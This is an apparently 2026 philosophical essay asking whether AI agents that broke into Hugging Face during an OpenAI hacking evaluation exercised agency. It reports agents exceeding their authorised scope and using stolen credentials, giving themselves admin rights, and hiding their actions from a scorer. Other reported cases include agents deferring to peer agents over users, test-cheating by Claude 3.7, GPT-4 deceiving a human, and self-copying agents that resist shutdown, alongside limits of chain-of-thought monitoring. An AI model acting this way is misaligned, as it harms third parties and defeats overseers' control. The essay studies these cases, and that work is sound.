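In the incidents at Anthropic, the models had usually mistaken other people's computers for part of the exercise. In this case, the investigators found no agent that concluded Hugging Face was meant to be part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The check for this awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it shows that agents often recognised the limit, but not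 exactly how many did.

Recognising that the activity was malicious rarely stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it suspected another agent was using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious files, which it called malicious activity. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials.

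Agents sometimes accepted limits from one another. One had found email credentials in the rented sandbox and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials and found the first way into the company's servers.

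The veto system was not always a serious check. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as approval.

The investigators also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered warning a person. They found only three to six genuine examples, and none of those agents warned anyone. One considered reporting exposed credentials but decided this was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user," and did not look for another way to reach someone. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

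### What training had rewarded

The independent investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way, so the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which made such behaviour more likely in future.

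This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began when agents generalised from exercises in which it had deliberately taught them to collaborate using a tool made for the purpose.

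The research model had also been in training while the earlier message board and the unintended route to the internet existed. This makes it less surprising that its agents created another board in July, though they had to find a new way to do it. OpenAI's training had rewarded this kind of behavior, although OpenAI hadn't intended to teach it.

Agents were also more likely to join the board and the attack when their tasks were harder. Those that reasoned for longer had more chances to probe their sandboxes. OpenAI had let some agents reason for much longer than its public products allow, in order to measure the models' maximum ability.

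After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents taking ExploitGym would break into systems outside their scope under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when agents ran in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, with its standing instructions, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the rate.

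## The argument that agents only extend their developers' setup

Supporters of the extension reading seldom set out their reasoning step by step. Assembled from what different people have argued, it is:

1. Developers supplied the means, such as tools, credentials, a network connection and computing power.
2. They supplied the goal, such as finding a flag or researching healthcare spending.
3. Training supplied the persistence with which the agents pursued that goal.
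4. A system whose means, goal and dispositions all come from others has no agency of its own.
5. So the agents' conduct only extended what their developers had set up.

Few people hold every part of this argument. Loris Degioanni, the founder of Sysdig, comes closest to the premises about means and goals. He told Live Science that an agent's autonomy begins with what a human gives it, "such as tasks, credentials, tools or access", and ends with the guardrails a human puts around it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that people outside a language model define the errors and rewards that shape it in training. They deny that the model is an agent, partly because it generates no goals of its own. Social Europe's article on the Hugging Face incident gives a similar reason. Degioanni doesn't go that far, since he thinks agents decide how to reach the goals people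 set.

### Autonomy as a design decision

One way to support the argument is to treat an agent's independence as its developers' choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They call it a "deliberate design decision" because developers can vary it while keeping the model, tools and environment the same. As an example, they describe five ways to build an agent for a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

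| Level | Role of the user | Who does the work | What happens at an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The user deals with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two agree on a plan and divide the tasks | The agent reports a paywall, and the user decides whether to skip the article |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for direction and preferences | The agent asks for what only the user has, such as login details |
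| 4 | Approver | The agent makes most choices itself and asks for approval of important actions | The agent asks for a login or a key, and otherwise does without |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent keeps trying solutions, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle |

The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website had a research task much like this one. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when it was blocked. A level 4 agent would have asked its user for help or left the page alone. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent considered notifying someone and noted that it had no user. OpenAI had set up those runs so that the agents had nobody to consult, which supports the view that their independence was part of the setup.

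But Feng and colleagues define agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they use "intention" broadly enough to cover AI. They don't conclude that such agents lack agency. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. By these definitions, developers who move an agent from level 2 to level 5 remove the user from the work without removing the agent's capacity to act. Similarly, a hospital decides how closely to supervise a new doctor, but she treats her patients herself either way.

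Developers also can't fully control how autonomously an agent acts. A harness can enforce an approval step, but training can only make a model more likely to ask for approval. Live Science reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI found in tests that the model had problems keeping to the scope of a task and seeking authorisation before certain actions. OpenAI evidently wanted an agent that would consult people more reliably.

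Feng and colleagues suggest that using a level 5 agent may be justified in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym were supposed to be in a sandbox. OpenAI let them work without supervision, without choosing the range of things they ended up doing.

### Who supplied the means

The premise that developers supply the means agents use holds for the tools, the model and the computers it ran on, but not for much of what the agents used at Hugging Face. They took other people's credentials and gained control of a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal. The South African technology site ITWeb points out that somebody other than the agents paid for every machine they touched, but the payer was not always OpenAI.

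A supporter could correctly reply that OpenAI supplied the skill with which the agents took these things. Counting that skill, though, makes the premise true of nearly everyone. A locksmith who burgles a house uses methods he learned from a teacher, but we don't say that the teacher supplied the open door or that the burglary only extended the teacher's course.

Supplying a tool doesn't authorise every use of it. If a firm gives an employee passwords and he uses them to embezzle, the firm has neither permitted the theft nor committed it. So even where developers did supply the means, that doesn't establish whether they permitted the act or whether the agent itself acted.

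Degioanni's phrase about guardrails raises a further difficulty, because he also advises companies to assume that agents will try to go beyond their guardrails and to limit the damage if they succeed. If an agent's autonomy ended at its guardrails, it could not go beyond them. An agent's conduct can therefore extend past the guardrails, which are part of what people intended.

### Who chose the subgoals

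Degioanni's point that agents fill in "the blanks we leave for them" is the most interesting defence of the premise about goals. An agent has to interpret whatever its instructions leave unstated, and he says an outside observer can't easily tell this interpretation from autonomy.

People usually use an agent so that they can leave some steps unspecified. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way to their destination. Passengers name the destination and expect the car to choose the turns. People who set a goal for an AI agent likewise expect it to find subgoals, the intermediate results it needs along the way.

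In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had asked the agents only for a flag. Along the way, the agents formed the subgoals of learning about the scorer and obtaining credentials for Hugging Face. The problem lay in these subgoals, which the premise doesn't cover.

A gap in the instructions also doesn't determine what an agent does, since most of the British test runs had the same gaps and led to nothing unsanctioned. And the instructions already ruled out some of the conduct in 2026. ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one specified weakness, which excluded an attack on another company.

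In *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, Boran (2026) offers a different deflationary account. Writing in March, before the summer's incidents, she discusses *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands. A researcher who did not own one of the agents, Ash, asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no proper tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and claimed the message was gone, though it was still on the mail provider's server. The next day, Ash revealed the secret's existence by posting publicly about the incident.

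Boran attributes this to a poor grasp of boundaries, authority and consequences, not to strategy. That seems right about Ash, but an incompetent system can still have agency. A person gave Ash the goal of deleting the email. The method Ash would normally use was missing, so it came up with a very bad subgoal that nobody had asked for, which was to wipe the email setup.

Another case in the study better fits the view that agents only extend their developers' setup. Researchers prompted two agents to relay messages to each other, and the agents continued for at least nine days, starting background processes that never ended. They needed no new subgoal to keep going because they had an instruction and nothing to stop them, like a computer worm that keeps copying itself long after its author has forgotten it. The premise about goals explains some misbehaviour well, but not the attack on Hugging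 Face, where the agents kept finding new things to pursue.

### What training supplied

During training, a program adjusts a model to reduce a measured error or to earn a reward. Barandiaran and Almendros are right that people outside the model define both, and nobody has proposed another source for the persistence of the 2026 agents. But the word "supplied" is ambiguous, because a developer may train a model to have a trait deliberately or produce the trait by accident.

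OpenAI wanted its research model to be persistent and collaborative, but accidentally rewarded it for giving itself administrator rights. Rewards depend on the result that developers measure, so if an agent reaches that result by a method they never considered, training makes that method more likely too. Similarly, a school that judges its pupils only by their exam marks may teach some of them to cheat, but those pupils are still the ones cheating.

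Chai and Railton argue more generally that training can produce things nobody built into a program or fed into it, which people used to say was impossible. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and made entirely new moves. Its developers supplied the rules of the game and a method of learning, but not the moves, and they found that it played better as they removed human input.

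Barandiaran and Almendros could fairly reply that winning was still the developers' goal, however original the moves, but the premise we're testing is about dispositions. If "supplied" means "caused", the premise is true, but upbringing also causes people's dispositions. The premise is false of the dispositions that did the damage if "supplied" means "intended". The argument therefore works only if having outside causes is incompatible with agency, and only the fourth premise could give a reason to think so.

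### Endorsing one's own desires

A case for that premise can begin with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between having a desire and wanting to have it. Two people addicted to the same drug both want to take it. One wishes he didn't and feels that the craving overpowers him, while the other is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt thought that someone acts of his own free will only if he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He used "wanton" for a creature, such as an animal or a small child, that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

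Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe a similar view held by Gerald Dworkin, that autonomy requires the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. Their example is a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he begins to question his work, goes through an identity crisis, and becomes a peace activist. His first values came from someone else, but he could examine and replace them. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

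The 2026 agents showed little sign of such a capacity. One agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines decided not to because of the ethical risk, and another considered whether to sacrifice its run. Both were choosing between actions, and neither asked whether passing the test was worth wanting. Asking them afterwards wouldn't help much, because Mythos 5's statements about its beliefs differed so much from what it did. On Frankfurt's view, the agents were probably wantons at best.

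But wantons act. A dog acts when it digs up a bone, and Frankfurt himself thought that even a spider acts when it walks. Wantons lack free will, which is a stronger requirement than agency.

Frankfurt also denied that the source of a desire affects whether a person acts freely. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes him as writing that how freely a person acts and how autonomous his choice is "do not depend on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". An agent that endorsed a goal its developers had given it would therefore meet his standard for acting freely. His account supports the claim that the 2026 agents lacked something important, but the reason is not that their goals came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

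### Norms of one's own

A stricter account comes from biology. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
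- Normativity: the system regulates that activity by goals or norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The argument's model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps the reactions going. Sugar is good for the bacterium because these processes would break down without food. So when it swims towards sugar, it is acting by a standard that comes from its own need to survive.

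Other cases meet only some of the conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't serve any goal of hers. A kitten whose mother warms it gets something it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

Barandiaran and colleagues had trouble defining the second condition in terms of energy or cause. A gliding bird uses very little energy of its own, and someone who dives off a cliff falls in nearly the same way as someone who slips. Their solution is to look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

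dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The first two equations describe how each changes under the influence of both. Q is the set of conditions that govern this influence, and p is a part of Q that the system can alter during a period T. In the third equation, the change in p depends on S alone. Unlike a person who slips, a diver changes the conditions herself by using her muscles to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely.

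The agents in these incidents nearly meet this condition. When an agent at OpenAI got past the network controls, it changed what all its later tool calls could reach. Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply the three conditions to language models, accept that tools and memory bring a model somewhat closer to meeting this one. They compare a language model on its own to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself.

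Barandiaran and Almendros think language models completely fail the other two conditions. People build the model and keep it running, and its own activity doesn't sustain it. If an agent fails its task, the servers stay on. A flag isn't good for the agent the way sugar is good for a bacterium. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a norm of staying in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people's purposes shaped the text it learned from, but the model itself has no purposes.

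One of their supporting claims is that a language model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This describes an early chatbot better than the 2026 agents, which recognised within a run that a method had failed or that a task was impossible. They could reply that each tool result is a prompt, and that recognising a failure is different from having something at stake in it. The second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

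The message board as a whole does not seem to be a self-sustaining system either, although Barandiaran and colleagues allow that networks of social habits could qualify. The agents relied on one another's posts and made rules for working together, but OpenAI supplied the computing power, and the board would have ended when the tests did, whatever the agents posted.

By this account, a bacterium has agency, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had none. That result is defensible if the question is whether anything matters to the system itself. But functional accounts of agency, which are based on whether a system pursues a goal flexibly, are more useful for explaining why an agent attacked one server instead of another.

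Barandiaran and colleagues' account also doesn't support the idea that a system can't be an agent if others supplied what it is made from or the norms it follows. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they discuss simple, laboratory-made systems that resemble cells. Such a system would be an agent if it maintained itself and regulated its surroundings accordingly, even if chemists had supplied every molecule in it. They also accept that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside. These norms can still count as the individual's own if it takes them on and is then affected by its success or failure in meeting them.

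### Agents that pay their own way

A third proposal requires economic independence. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that could sustain and extend its own operation without human involvement. It would need four properties:

- It works without a person overseeing it in real time.
- It obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
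- It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- It changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there. At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by ending the process or withdrawing its credentials. At level 2, the agent's expected income E[R] covers its costs:

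E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent's costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments, and repeating failed work. One agent reportedly made roughly $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. If an agent earned $200 every week and cost a dollar an hour to run, a price Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap system, it would spend $168 a week on running and have $32 left for everything else.

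A level 2 agent still depends on whoever hosts it. At level 3, the agent sets up copies of itself faster than anyone can remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ is a rate). At level 4, it also revises its own strategies and code well enough to survive when companies change their defences.

The agents in the 2026 incidents were at level 1. They worked without oversight and changed their methods, but their developers or evaluators paid for the model. ITWeb says the agents in the July attack "earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute". OpenAI could also end their runs. ITWeb reports that they persisted after Hugging Face locked them out, attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until OpenAI began shutting them down on 19 July.

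Some deployed agents are closer to self-sovereignty. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, which has run since 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, launch crypto tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. They run on hardware that can seal an agent's keys so that even its deployer can't extract them. Some agents have survived under market pressure and others have died out.

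| Requirement | Agents in the 2026 incidents | Spore.fun agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects on its desires and endorses them | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Actively shapes its interaction with its surroundings | Largely | Largely |
| Keeps itself going by its own activity | No | Partly, through its earnings |
| Has norms that arise from its own survival | No | Arguably, since an agent that can't pay its costs stops running |
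| Earns and spends what it needs to run | No | Yes, when it succeeds |
| Copies itself to survive a shutdown | No | Breeds successors |

Qu and colleagues don't claim that agents can already sustain themselves reliably. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance work in which the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the jobs successfully, though newer agents may do better. They also expect small errors to build up over long periods of work.

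Even full self-sovereignty would be a poor test of agency, because a computer worm can spread faster than people can remove it without having agency, and a child has agency even if their parents pay for everything. Independence from a sponsor mainly affects who can stop an agent. A self-sovereign agent's ultimate goal could still come from the person who launched it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that people deploy such agents to earn money.

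### Designed people

Philosophers who study free will have imagined people whose goals and dispositions all come from someone else. If getting them from someone else ruled out agency, these people would have no agency.

In Alfred Mele's case, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She knows that past and those laws, and she wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. So she creates a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up, thinks about what to do and does it, as Diana planned.

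Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases, in each of which Professor Plum decides to kill someone called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish and leads to the decision.
2. His makers programmed him from the start to reason in this way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to reason in this way.
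4. He is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

AI agents resemble Plum in several of the cases at once. Training is like the programming in the second case, and learning from human writing is a little like the upbringing in the third. A hidden instruction on a web page, which an agent reads just before it acts, is more like the button in the first case.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. De Marco and Cyr explain that arguments of this kind usually aim to show that nobody in a deterministic world is free or responsible. The same reasoning counts against the premise about supplied origins. People don't choose their first desires, so if Ernie has no agency because Diana supplied his dispositions, it is hard to see why people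 shaped by genes, parents and teachers would have any.

One of the two main ways philosophers resist the argument is to take what De Marco and Cyr call a hard line and insist that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt must say this in nearly every case, because he thinks responsibility depends only on what goes on in the person's head around the time of the action. *Zygote Argument Remixed* replaces the goddess with two parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do. Those intentions seem irrelevant to whether he is responsible 30 years later. Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person should start undecided about whether the ordinary man in the fourth case is responsible and, if the cases don't differ, remain undecided about the first.

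Others take a soft line and look for a difference between manipulated people and the rest of us. One proposed difference is that manipulation bypasses a person's own capacities. In another of Mele's cases, psychologists replace a kind woman's values with a killer's while she sleeps, so she never has the chance to accept or reject the new ones. But bypassing doesn't distinguish Ernie from other people, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. It doesn't obviously apply to a model's first training either.

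Another possible reason Ernie isn't responsible is that Diana planned the very act he performs, whereas nobody else plans what most people do. This reason doesn't readily extend to the agents in the incident. OpenAI neither planned nor foresaw their attack on Hugging Face, so in this respect they are more like ordinary people than like Ernie.

Hakli and Mäkelä defend a different soft line, which they take from Mele. They imagine a robot whose engineers have given it every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible, because it matters how it got those capacities. Two people could be psychologically alike in every relevant way, but if one of them had her values imposed on her, only the other would be autonomous.

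Hakli and Mäkelä give the most direct defence of the idea that origins matter, and it is about autonomy and responsibility. They note that robots count as agents on several philosophical accounts, and that most roboticists and many philosophers would credit robots with simple beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't argue that an engineered history deprives robots of agency or of these mental states.

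The same limitation affects all the designed-agent cases. The philosophers who devised them disagree about whether Plum is to blame, but they describe him as deciding to kill White and then killing him. If he had not acted, the neuroscientists would not have made him do anything, and there would be no question of whether to blame him. So even a philosopher who thinks that manipulation removes all responsibility can accept that the manipulated person exercised agency. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against the fourth premise than they would be against a similar premise about responsibility.

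Mele and Pereboom assume that Ernie and Plum have the ordinary capacities of an adult human, so their examples don't show that AI agents have agency. The examples do show that a system with the right capacities doesn't lose its agency just because someone else supplied them. Whether the 2026 agents had those capacities depends on how they behaved, which we can't infer from their origins.

### Ultimate goals and permission

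A supporter of the extension reading can give up the claim about origins and still argue that agents don't replace the main goal they are given. The mercenary in Hakli and Mäkelä's story could replace the goals he got from his father. The agents in the incidents found many subgoals but never replaced their main goal. Both Anthropic and AISI concluded that their agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. At Hugging Face, some agents helped others in ways that didn't improve their own scores, but OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, so this isn't good evidence of an independent goal.

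Chai and Railton point out that animals and people form and change their final goals as well as their plans, and that this makes them more flexible when circumstances change. The general idea of agency doesn't require someone else to set the goal. The extension reading is right that, on the present evidence, AI agents have no final goals of their own, so their agency is narrower than people's, if they have any. But they could still be agents, as an employee is when she pursues goals her employer chose.

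The argument does not show that anyone permitted the agents' acts. Its premises are about where an agent's means, goals and dispositions came from, but permission depends on the consent of the system's owner, and Hugging Face never gave it. Even if every premise were correct, the break-in would be unauthorised, just as a worm's entry into a stranger's computer is.

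## The argument that crossing a known limit shows agency

Several agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part in it. No thermostat or computer worm does anything like that. People who think the agents exercised agency often rely on such cases. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. The agent represented a limit on what it was allowed to do.
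2. It represented its own act as going beyond that limit.
3. It weighed the limit against its goal and went ahead.
4. Behaviour is action if what a system represents and pursues explains it.
5. Nobody had asked for the act, so it was the agent's own.

The first three steps closely match the chain of thought of the agent that called the attack out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

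### Who argues this way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, come close to this argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so the systems already do things nobody told them to. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. Some users reported that it also hid the cheating, such as by putting the answers in a different file. Yudkowsky and Soares think this indicates "some knowledge that the user wanted something else".

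They conclude only that if a screwdriver could plan its way out of the toolbox, it might be time to stop thinking of it as just a tool. They also expect AI systems to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. But the evidence that Claude knew about a limit is weak, because a program can move code to another file for ordinary reasons.

Another of their examples includes some of the model's reasoning. GPT-4 was trying to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It reasoned that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The reasoning shows a plan to deceive the worker, but not whether the model regarded the CAPTCHA as a rule or only as an obstacle.

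Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes stronger claims about danger than about agency. Writing in a personal capacity, she described the agents' motives as concerning and their willingness to help one another as altruism. She thought the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She also expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up their own hidden operation inside an AI company. Someone who denied that agents have any agency could still accept her forecast, because it depends on what they will be able to do and what they will tend to pursue.

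Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI, defines agency as "the initiative to act" in *Agency and Agents* (2026), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He says the Hugging Face attack and the British tests show that an agent can plan, adjust its plan, coordinate over time and involve real people without being asked. He denies that they show consciousness, or that AI wants things the way people do.

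Mollick's definition of agency doesn't mention limits, so crossing one is at most one way of showing agency under that definition. In one case, an agent he was using took the initiative without breaking any rule he had given it. He had asked two agents to help him with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He blamed himself because he had earlier given it permission to send email.

### Limits that an agent doesn't recognise

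An agent can run into a limit without recognizing it as one. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, one of them received an error message, concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait. If it had found another way in, it would have bypassed a deliberate control while believing that the server was just busy.

The argument applies only to incidents in which the agent knew the limit, which rules some out. In Anthropic's tests, the models mostly mistook other people's computers for part of the exercise and seldom considered whether they had permission. Most of the evidence for the argument therefore comes from the Hugging Face attack, where the agents often stated the limit themselves.

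Knowing about a limit while crossing it isn't enough to show agency. A man at a funeral who feels a sneeze coming knows that he ought to keep quiet and that everyone will hear him. Neither thought explains the sneeze, and he doesn't sneeze intentionally. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the agent weighed the limit against its goal, and nearly all the evidence for that premise is text that the agents wrote.

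### Whether the chain of thought drove the act

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A common test is to slip a hint into a question, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Their chains of thought are still more faithful than those of models without that training.

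In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the rest of the output changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning text probably had little influence on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But it also reports that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well.

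A model's chain of thought can omit influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the model needed its chain of thought, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

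No single faithfulness figure applies to the 2026 agents. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues did have the raw chains of thought, which may be more faithful than the answers users see, according to another study cited in *Lie to Me*.

Some parts of an agent's chain of thought deserve more trust than others. The Hugging Face attack took days, and each step depended on earlier results, which an agent could carry forward only as text. Its plans and its notes about what had worked were therefore probably necessary. But an agent could have attacked Hugging Face just as well without writing that the attack was out of scope, so that remark might have had no effect.

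Another difficulty, raised by the studies of hints, is that an agent's training may have influenced its decision more than the reasons it wrote down. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its research model for similar behaviour in training. An agent that cited its peers' example might have continued without any peers.

There is better evidence that the agents recognised the limit. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked hard to disguise the record of their actions from the scorer they expected, but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. So they probably weren't writing their thoughts for an audience. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A developer that punished incriminating thoughts but still rewarded success might teach a model to leave those thoughts out.

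The agents' remarks also made their conduct look worse. If the remarks served only to excuse the attack, we would expect them to describe Hugging Face as a permitted target, as Mythos 5 described its own target as simulated. Instead, the agents wrote that the user had authorised something else. This supports the premises about recognising a limit more than the premise about weighing it.

A direct test would change the factor that the agent called decisive. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For the agent that cited an impossible task, investigators with access to the research model could give it a solvable task and see whether its behaviour changes.

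### Whether "out of scope" was a rule or a phrase

Security testers often write that something is "out of scope", so the phrase appears in many of the discussions of hacking that language models are trained on. A model might produce the phrase in a similar setting without representing any rule. If an agent does represent a rule, it should be able to apply that rule to cases the wording doesn't mention, and the rule should sometimes affect what the agent does.

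The agents met the first condition. Their instructions didn't discuss Hugging Face, but agents correctly inferred that it was excluded. Still, language models easily make short inferences of this kind.

The rules that agents made for one another provide more detailed evidence. Wijk and colleagues describe a shared file that only one agent, its owner, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy, but considered whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent and found one in which an agent had waited a while and then acted. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its copy. The owner later returned and thanked it for taking over.

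The agent treated the rule as normally applying, considered what would justify an exception, and used a procedure that gave others a chance to object. This behavior is hard to explain as the repetition of a stock phrase.

Another agent found credentials for a cloud service, noted that nothing on the message board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It had checked whether the other agents' rules covered its act but ignored the account's owner.

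These cases suggest that agents could represent rules, and that many gave more weight to the board's rules than to the user's or Hugging Face's. An agent can represent a limit without accepting it as a reason to stop, just as a tourist can know which foods a religion forbids without giving them up himself. The argument requires only that the agent represent the limit, because rejecting a rule doesn't make someone less of an agent, as with an embezzler who has contempt for his firm's rules.

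### Playing the part of a hacker

OpenAI gave the agents a hacking exercise, so perhaps they were only behaving as hackers do in stories. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of this idea. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. If the text begins by describing a polite assistant, the most likely continuation is what a polite assistant would say, so the model plays that character. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that such a system acts, but doesn't act "for itself", and that it is role play "all the way down", with no real self behind the characters.

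Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot plays a character. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object, then at the end names one that fits them all. If the player asks it to generate the last reply again, it may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is equally unsettled, because many characters fit the conversation so far and each new line rules some out.

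Some of the messages between the Hugging Face agents read like fiction. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably end its run, then tried to put it off. Another told it to honour its commitment because the results would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against going ahead but fairness favoured it, and it seems to have decided to keep its word. An AI agent has no gut, and the phrase plainly comes from human writing. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model might play the rogue AI of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* because its training data contains so many examples.

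But their account was about models before fine-tuning. They say that the effect of further training is unclear, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. OpenAI's research model had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards a result whether or not the model acted in character to reach it. Such training can produce persistence that doesn't come from a story.

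The game of twenty questions also depends on the chatbot having nowhere to record its choice. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it could commit to an object by writing it in a private monologue. The 2026 agents had both a chain of thought and a message board, and they recorded commitments that other agents relied on. For example, PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer used them to decide what it didn't need to repeat.

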